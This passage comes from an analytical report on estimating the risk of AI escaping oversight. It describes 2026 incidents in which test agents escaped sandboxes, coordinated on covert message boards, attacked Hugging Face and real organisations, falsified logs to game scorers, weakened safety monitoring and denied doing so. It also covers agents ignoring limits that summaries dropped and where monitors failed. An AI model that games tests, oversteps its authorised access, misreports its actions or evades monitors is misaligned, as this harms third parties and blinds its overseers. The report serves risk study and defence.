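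The PocketOS deletion is a mixed case. It counts as a security failure if that term includes wrongly assumed barriers, because Crane believed the key could only manage domains. If he had known the key's real scope and left it there anyway, he would have been granting a permission. The day before the deletion, PocketOS would have answered "no" in a survey on whether companies' agents could delete live data. Estimates should therefore give more weight to an inventory of what the keys on an agent's machine can do than to such a survey.

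The project's written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps without a request, and the agent later listed the rules it had broken. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but deletions made through the route the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route. This protects the data however an agent gets a key, if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

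### When an agent loses track of its limits

Agents on long jobs produce more text than they can keep in working memory, so the software around them replaces older parts with a summary. The summary may record the goal and progress but omit an instruction such as "wait for approval". *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such an instruction is omitted.

Agents worked on ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace, such as sorting email or moving a dataset. The experiment varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent's working memory contained its limits, and whether the simulation offered a forbidden action that the agent could technically carry out. The operator's authorisation never changed, and there was always a permitted way to finish. Five models each attempted six tasks five times under each of the eight combinations of conditions, for a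 total of 1,200 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised that had a real effect within the simulation.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in memory | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. The informative comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Urgency mattered less, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available.

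Ying and colleagues then tried ten new tasks, all urgent, with the limits missing and a forbidden action available. Agents violated the limits in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% for the best model to 92% for the worst. When the researchers repeated the runs with the limits restored, there were no violations. On four of these tasks, they also tested a summary that kept the limits. It worked as well as the full text, with no violations in 100 runs, compared with violations in 87% of runs when the summary left the limits out.

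The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real summaries lose them. The result of zero also applies only to the ten later tasks. In the first study, agents that still had their limits broke them in 28 of the 300 runs where they could. By this measure, an agent "loses control" even if it only deletes some emails without authority, which is far less serious than escaping oversight.

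The results still count against a common reason for granting broad permissions, that the agent has clear instructions not to use them. An estimator who gives such instructions any weight should check whether the software around the agent keeps them in memory for the whole job.

### The AI-box games

The coding agents in these tests didn't have to persuade anyone, but the AI in the early role-play games had no other way to get out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), played the AI in two of these games in 2002, each a text conversation of at least two hours. Both people playing the gatekeeper had said beforehand that they would not release the AI, but both did.

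Yudkowsky and the gatekeepers agreed not to publish the conversations. He later reported playing three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

If we believe the players, the games show that a person who has resolved to keep an AI in a box will not always do so. But they are almost useless for estimating how often people give in. Even if the man playing the AI had only a 30% chance of winning each game, he would win both of the first two 9% of the time. He won three of the five games in total, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Without transcripts, nobody can check whether he used an argument that would work on a trained guard or one that depended on the game setting.

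It is also hard to tell whether the games overestimate or underestimate how readily people would release a real AI. Gatekeepers lost little by giving in, which made release easier than it would be in reality. But they faced a human player, and a future AI might be much more persuasive.

### Does an AI need people to cooperate?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks that fears of an all-powerful AI misunderstand how power works. *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group he belongs to, summarises an early version of his argument. One fallacy he describes is assuming that superior computing ability would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Such control depends on people, who own the equipment, supply the electricity and do the repairs. A machine would need their cooperation to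 gain physical power and to keep it. Georgia Tech quotes him as saying that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology".

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's views and not those of the whole institute, accepts that AI systems could end up depending on people's consent and predicts that people will give it. It argues that people will connect the best available AI to whatever they can because doing so saves money and sometimes lives. Those who insist on understanding the AI's decisions will then lose to competitors who don't. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good AI systems, and the firm that checks every trade loses to the one that trades without checking. Finally, people will come to depend on the system too much to withdraw it. A hospital that saves twice as many patients with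 AI, for example, couldn't go back to saving the old number without appearing to kill the patients the AI would have saved.

The essay also argues that saying "we can just shut it down" confuses what is physically possible with what people are likely to decide. It gives an example from 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

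The disagreement is mostly about how people will behave. Even if Mueller is right that an AI needs cooperation, the risk could be high because people may cooperate readily. It could also be low if people don't grant the permissions that matter most, even if MIRI is right that AI is useful.

The evidence from programming fits MIRI's prediction well. Users gave coding agents broad authority voluntarily, did so more as they gained experience, and often looked for ways to avoid being asked for approval. According to Anthropic, users of auto mode in business teams submit about 25% more code changes. The difference may partly reflect who chooses the mode, but managers tend to find such figures persuasive.

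There is much less evidence about physical systems. Anthropic sampled almost a million agent actions from customers who build their own products on its models. Nearly half were software engineering, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These classifications are rough because Claude made them with limited information about what customers had built, but they suggest that by early 2026 most agents did not have the kind of authority that MIRI has in mind.

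MIRI's investment example also doesn't apply easily to a power grid. A trading firm earns more by acting faster and can limit its loss on any one trade. A utility gains much less from switching power lines without review, while a large blackout could cost its managers their jobs and lead the regulator to intervene. Competition will push utilities towards AI too, but probably more slowly, and first in places where they can undo mistakes.

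It seems at least 50% likely that by 2030 at least one large utility somewhere will let a general-purpose agent operate equipment without approval of each step. Narrow AI programs already have such authority at a few sites, and there are thousands of utilities. For any particular utility, a range from 1% to 20% seems reasonable. Both estimates are judgements, since no public count of such cases exists. Neither is the probability of giving an agent enough authority to cause a catastrophe, because many utilities would grant control of one pump before any granted control of a region.

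### When people refused or withdrew access

If people never took access back, Mueller's point about cooperation would offer little comfort. But several companies and governments did so in 2026.

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that in June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take some of its models offline entirely. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that nobody can pull back from AI once it is in use. Two months later, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity abilities (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI has also said that it paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and rebuilt its safety system.

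None of these restrictions settles how readily people grant dangerous permissions, because delayed access can still be granted later. By October, Anthropic was opening its most powerful models to more security teams, and by November the public could use a later version of Astra.

Refusal by one company may also achieve little if a competitor takes its place. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research company FAR.AI, says that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." The article reports that after Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement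 left broad room for military use.

In each of the withdrawals, one company could act alone or one government could put pressure on it. MIRI's harder case is a shutdown that many countries and companies must agree to while their economies depend on the system. Nothing in 2026 tested that. An estimator might therefore give withdrawal a fairly high probability when a single owner sees a clear problem, and a much lower one when competitors must act together.

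These cases show that people can refuse permissions, but a refusal rate calculated from them would be misleading, because newspapers report when a company takes a powerful model offline and hardly anyone reports a manager's routine approval of another agent.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

In late November 2026, the argument turned to models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who feared that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models.

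When a company restricts a model to internal use, customers can't use it, so far fewer people can connect it to a hospital or a bank. But the company's own staff may still give the model a great deal of access, including to the code and computers the company uses to build its next model.

In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, one of many exploratory versions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff nevertheless used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anyone who estimated that Model 2 had no access because it was unreleased would have been badly wrong.

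Anthropic's staff also use auto mode by default, so a second AI model reviews many of their agents' actions. In one example Anthropic gives, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and stopped the agent before it granted that authority on the person's behalf.

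Of the three options, only halting training avoids creating the more powerful models. Under the other two, an estimate needs a separate figure for what staff let the strongest models do. Approval rates from paying customers are weak evidence for that figure, because staff use different tools and more powerful models, and have access to more sensitive systems.

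## Which safeguards failed in the 2026 incidents

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 began inside AI companies, during tests in which staff had told models to hack something. To estimate risk from these incidents, it helps to ask of each one what security flaw the agents used, what people had permitted, what warning people missed, and which later steps towards catastrophe did not happen. This is more useful than settling on a single cause, such as a software flaw or a disobedient model, as many accounts did.

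### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in its own sandbox.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

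OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. According to the report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, downloaded four private collections of source code, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

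A defect in the test led to the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of the tasks are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for another way to get a passing score.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many agents already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. On either reading, the agents did not need a hostile aim to attack another company. Broken or impossible tasks are common in AI testing, so an estimator should not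 assume that only a malicious system would take the "harmful attempt" step.

### What the agents exploited and what people had allowed

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the service. They then found working credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and combined them with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. The attack used security failures at OpenAI, at Hugging Face and among Hugging Face's users.

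OpenAI had also deliberately connected the agents to the package service so that they could install software, and many jobs shared a single credential for it. In May, agents used that credential to leave each other notes without exploiting a security flaw. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that worked longer were more likely to start probing their surroundings.

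The company had also removed or never installed several safeguards. It switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because refusals would have kept the tests from measuring how well the model could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists other protections that customers' agents have and these agents lacked: standing instructions to stay within bounds, a second AI model that reviews risky actions, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The need for a realistic measurement explains the missing filters but not the missing monitors, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not change a test result. OpenAI had been running such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

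OpenAI says the missing protections would have made a large difference. It reports that the software and instructions surrounding its public models cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in later experiments, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but they probably overstate what the safeguards would have achieved in July. OpenAI had refined its monitoring with this incident in mind, and no outsider checked the results, because the investigation Wijk and colleagues had agreed to did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

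These protections were all missing for much the same reason, which was that OpenAI protected its tests less thoroughly than its products, so they should not be counted as separate layers. Someone who gave each of three layers an independent 10% chance of failing would estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of all three failing, but for an internal test in July 2026 the true chance was close to one.

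OpenAI describes an agent that acted on permission from another agent rather than a human. It paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in approved settings, which may have made them too willing to accept such messages. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. A few refused, and some took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data, but individual refusals offer little protection if hundreds of other agents continue.

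### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had three chances to recognise the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

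The third warning came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the package service. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the route they knew about. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents got back on the internet by a different route.

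Detection worked at least partly in each incident, and the failures came afterwards, when people had to decide what the evidence meant and whom to tell. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the messages. They repaired a compromised server, which is the right response to a single break-in, but the agents that had found one way in were about to resume work alongside it.

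The decision of 27 June is the hardest to judge because OpenAI has not published the reasons for it. Tracing an alert to one's own test is normally reassuring because it means there is no outside attacker, but in this case the test itself was the danger. The responders seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

OpenAI has since changed the rule. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would help a team that was unsure what was happening, but it might not have stopped the June run, because staff could have counted "these are our own agents" as a false alarm. The company is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert. This addresses a different failure from the one in June, when people did answer.

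An estimate therefore needs separate probabilities that somebody notices and that they stop the agent once they have noticed. A single high probability that "monitoring works" would have hidden the lower of the two.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly by the standards of Mandiant's cases, in which the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, but the agents had gained wide control within 13 hours.

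### Agents inside OpenAI's own systems

The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came from a separate intrusion into its own network. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets that day, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says these events played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

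Same-day detection can achieve little if people respond slowly. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, early enough to prevent the worst of the incident. Agents began reading the secrets at about 14:43, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluations until 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Detection and response could also fail together, since an agent with credentials for the monitoring tool might be able to interfere with monitoring and weaken both.

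The episode bears on whether an AI could stay active after people try to stop it. The agents that left the material behind had obtained access that others could still use six days later, even if those agents were no longer running. Access has to be withdrawn separately from ending an agent's run, and OpenAI had only partly withdrawn it.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it succeeded in shutting the models down, but in stages. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff then found one more version, still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI does not describe any agent resisting. The shutdown was delayed because staff had to find everything that was running,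 which would be harder if some of it were on other people's machines.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company halted all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and took one day to find the three incidents.

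In each incident, Claude's task was to find data hidden on a machine in a fictional company. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built it. The models then got into real organisations' systems using only weak passwords and services that required no password.

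The open connection counts as a security failure, but Anthropic had also given the models a kind of permission. It had told them to attack something without specifying in any prompt which systems they could attack.

The models behaved differently when given the same freedom. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented one. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the company was real but kept going. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

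The models wrote down signs that the systems were real, but nobody was reading the records during the runs. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have revealed the problem sooner. The victims gave no warning either, since the two that Anthropic could reach by then had noticed nothing.

### A fourth incident and a changed diagnosis

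Anthropic revised this account in September. Its first search had relied on an AI agent to look through the records and had missed some runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January 2026. The total is now four incidents in seven runs. The earliest went unnoticed for about seven months, rather than the three or so that the July figures had suggested.

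ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that in the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, identified the task as impossible and tried to abort it. The abort command, which should have been a safeguard, failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. The model then left the test environment, broke into an outside machine and continued until it had used up its text allowance. Testing software needs to let an agent end its own task, and a test of whether staff can stop an agent would not have revealed this fault.

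Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the number of bad cases, although Anthropic's own AI did most of the reading.

The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited what the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not change the model's behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked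 far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The research model stopped the attack on its own, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued in most cases. Anthropic therefore thinks its restraint may have been luck. A single run in which a model stops is not strong evidence of a reliable safeguard.

These experiments affect how much an estimator should count on clear instructions to prevent such incidents. Stating the limits of the task would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it might not have with Mythos 5, because a model that explains away evidence about where it is could also explain away a boundary. Disconnecting the internet was the dependable fix in both cases, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

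Anthropic also tested which of its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors caught them reliably. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and the checking model used in auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. OpenAI relies heavily on this general type of monitor. Such monitors may work well when a model writes openly that it is cheating, as OpenAI's agents did, but badly when the model has mistakenly concluded that nothing is wrong.

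### When testers connected the internet on purpose

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a related case in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

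The comparison with Anthropic's own incidents is useful because both involved the same model, Mythos 5. In one, a configuration error let the model reach the internet, and in the other, people chose to connect it. Both routes gave it internet access, and in both cases it then did things on outside systems that nobody had authorised. Better configuration would have prevented only the first case.

### Medicare, Meta and the message boards

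In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A gap of about three months could mean that OpenAI found the breach late, which would be a failure of monitoring, or that it found the breach early and reported it late, which would be a failure of disclosure. Either way, the portal's owner didn't know about the breach during that time, so it couldn't change its passwords or check whether the intruder had left anything behind.

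ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions Meta's disclosure that an internal model got out of a misconfigured sandbox. This case resembles Anthropic's more than OpenAI's because Meta and Anthropic each believed they had closed a connection that was open. Anyone estimating the chance that an AI escapes oversight should therefore give configuration errors at least as much weight as skilled hacking.

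Some of OpenAI's agents also left messages for each other on public websites, including a German wiki. Reuters found ten more sites, drawing on six independent investigators, according to ITPro. The agents had not hacked these sites, and the effect was more like spam. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July to one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, exposing a user's access key in a public log.

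These cases did little damage, but they show another way agents can get around a restriction. People had intended some agents only to read the web, but many public sites accept contributions from anyone, so the agents could leave messages without a stolen password. Anyone who grants "read-only" access to the open internet should therefore check what outside sites allow as well as the agent's own settings.

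By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October it described the two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine coding. ABC News reported that one of them falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Both agents were working for staff under ordinary instructions, so the problem also occurs outside tests that tell a model to hack. OpenAI told ITPro in September that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

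### Why the incidents went no further

None of these incidents came close to the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. The agents could have done more harm than they did, because they had administrator access at Hugging Face and could read its source code. One agent drafted a change to that code, but somebody or something closed the draft before it became part of the product. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its services.

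The main reason seems to be that the agents were only trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, but the group mostly worked on ways to fool the test's scorer. Causing a blackout would not have helped an agent that broke into a company to look for test answers. This is good news about those models in those tests, but it is only weak evidence about the safeguards against that kind of harm, because the agents never tested them.

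The harm was also limited because agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, largely because many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. They do not know why so many ended together. In the January run at Anthropic, an attack that no person had noticed ended when the model reached a limit on its allowance. Estimates should include limits of this kind, with a lower value for agents that companies leave running for weeks.

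In the chain of four steps, the incidents should considerably raise the estimated probability of access, especially for agents that staff are testing with reduced safeguards. They should also lower confidence that people will act on the first warning. They provide much less evidence about the last step. The agreement between OpenAI and the outside investigators excluded the question of whether these agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances.

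### How complete the record is

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, for their independent investigation of the company's agents. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded security failures, OpenAI's response and its planned repairs. Most of what is known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

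OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, which Wijk and colleagues could not run themselves. They state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

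The investigators also had roughly 1,300 records of individual agents to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It could in principle have misled them, though they saw no sign that it had.

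Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, all in small and obvious trials. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and did not consider human readers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. An estimate that relies on people reading logs should include some chance that the logs are wrong.

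Finally, the public hears mainly about incidents that companies look for and choose to disclose. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US law required OpenAI to report these incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German wiki but would not say when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said that OpenAI had refused to answer.

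A company may have published no incidents because its agents are safer or because it never searched. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, months after the earliest happened, and found the fourth only in a second search. OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four can't be used to rank the two companies, because the companies differ in what they count, how hard they searched and how many agents they run.

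### The incidents compared

A dash in the table marks a question that the accounts above leave open.

| Incident | Security flaw | What people had permitted | Missed warning | Later steps that did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Unknown software flaws at both companies; exposed user credentials | Access to a shared internal service; tests without the usual safeguards; restart on 7 July | Sighting in late May; alert on 27 June; outage on 4–5 July | No change to Hugging Face's released product; no lasting control |
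| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Software flaws; access material left by earlier agents | Evaluations still running after the earlier compromise | Incomplete clean-up after earlier intrusions; hours between alert and shutdown | No known effect on customers; no agent resisted shutdown |
| Anthropic's four incidents, earliest in January | Internet connection left on by mistake; weak or missing passwords | An instruction to attack, with no stated limits on targets | Signs in the run records that nobody read; victims unaware | No goal beyond the test; no coordination between agents |
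| UK AI Security Institute test, reported in August | – | Deliberate internet access, without cyber safeguards | – | – |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | – | – | Government not told until September | Direct effects minor, according to the prime minister |
| Meta's internal model | Sandbox configured wrongly | – | – | – |
| Messages on public websites, May to July | None needed on most sites | Web access meant for reading only | Outside researchers found many of the sites | Mostly spam-like effects |

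## Putting a probability on a single step

Each step in the argument that AI could escape oversight needs its own probability. For a few steps, somebody has counted past events, and an estimate can start from the count. For others, such as lasting control of a power grid, there is almost nothing to count and the number has to come from judgement. The same procedure helps in both cases:

1. Fix the event and the period. "A serious AI incident" is too vague, but an auditor could check whether "an AI agent entered another organisation's systems without authorisation during a safety test in 2027".
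2. Choose comparable cases, meaning past situations in which the same event could have happened for similar reasons.
3. Count the events in those cases and the exposure, which is the number of opportunities.
4. Correct for events that nobody noticed.
5. Adjust for the ways in which the future case differs from the past ones.
6. State a range, and name the evidence that would change it.

The wording of step 1 can change the count, so two careful people could look at the same month and count one event or none. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack on Hugging Face the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did things that would be a serious crime for a person. The attack does not count as a loss of control under the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use.

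### A rate from Anthropic's test runs

Anthropic's July 2026 review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems without authorisation during a cybersecurity evaluation. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a small count, and luck could easily have made it one or six. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution. It describes how many events to expect from many independent opportunities, each with the same small chance. If the true average were 0.62 incidents per 141,006 runs, three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.8, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These averages give a 95% interval for the rate of roughly 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

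Suppose Anthropic does another 100,000 similar runs. At a rate of 1 in 47,000, the expected number of incidents is 2.13. The chance of having none is e^(−2.13), about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance of at least one. At the ends of the interval, the chance of at least one is 36% and 99.8%.

### Problems with the rate

The Poisson calculation wrongly assumes that the runs were independent. All the incidents happened in Irregular's test environments, where the internet connection was open by mistake, and a fault like that affects many runs or none.

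This can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that next year's environments share a similar fault, and that incidents occur once in 9,400 runs if they do and never if they don't. The average rate is still 1 in 47,000, but the chance of at least one incident in 100,000 runs falls from 88% to about 20%, because the incidents are concentrated in one year out of five, with about 11 in that year. An estimator who counts configuration faults instead of incidents also has only one event to work with, so the upper end of the 95% interval is about 220 times the lower end, compared with 14 times for three events.

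The probability also depends on what is counted. Four of the six runs in the July review attacked the same company, so they form one incident. Incidents are the right unit for estimating how many organisations will suffer, while runs are better for measuring how often a model attacks when it has the chance. In OpenAI's case, counting each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as a separate event would be badly misleading, because they were reading the same messages.

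The denominator is the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones "where Claude could have obtained internet access", which leaves unclear how many had a working connection. If, for illustration, only 1,000 did, the rate among those runs would be 1 in 333. The rate among connected runs is the relevant one for anyone planning to deliberately connect an agent to the internet, and the 1 in 47,000 figure would be falsely reassuring.

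The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, and the wider search that followed it give more ways to calculate a rate.

| Count | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in the July review | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs with unauthorised access | 141,006 runs in the July review | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million records with possible signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
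| 4 incidents | About 481 million records in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |

The last figure is true but nearly useless for predicting what happens in hacking tests, because the 481 million records include training runs, logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The July total is flawed, but it is the closest match.

Runs also differ in length. The seven runs behind the four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. If Anthropic had limited that run to 1,000 actions, it would have ended before the attack. A per-run rate measured in short tests could therefore be much too low for agents that work for a week. Hours or actions would be a better measure of exposure than runs.

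Finally, the rate helps estimate only the probability of the access step. To escape oversight, an AI must also not be stopped in time, and that step needs a separate estimate. Nobody was watching these runs, so nobody tried to stop them, and the incidents are no evidence about whether an attempt would have worked.

### From the old rate to a forecast

Steps 4 to 6 of the procedure turn the rate into a forecast for the next 100,000 runs.

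To correct for unnoticed events, an estimator can borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and see how many marked ones turn up in the next. Anthropic's first search found three of the four known incidents, and its later, wider search found all four and nothing else as serious, which suggests that few remain undiscovered. But the method assumes that the two searches don't tend to miss the same incidents, and they may have, because Claude did much of the reading in both. An estimator could roughly correct the rate by multiplying it by four-thirds, which gives about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that the transcripts missed the first time were few compared with 141,006.

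The next possible adjustment is for newer models, but Anthropic's test results don't support one in either direction. Anthropic ran each model 150 times through a simulated hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those figures alone might justify cutting the rate by more than half, but Opus 4.7, which was responsible for four of the seven real runs, scored 22%, lower than either of the newer models. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

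Anthropic has also added monitors that block an agent when it probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitors reliably caught the known incidents in tests, but there is no public record of how they perform on new ones. The chance of at least one incident in 100,000 runs is about 76% if they stop 50% of attempts, 25% if they stop 90%, and 3% if they stop 99%.

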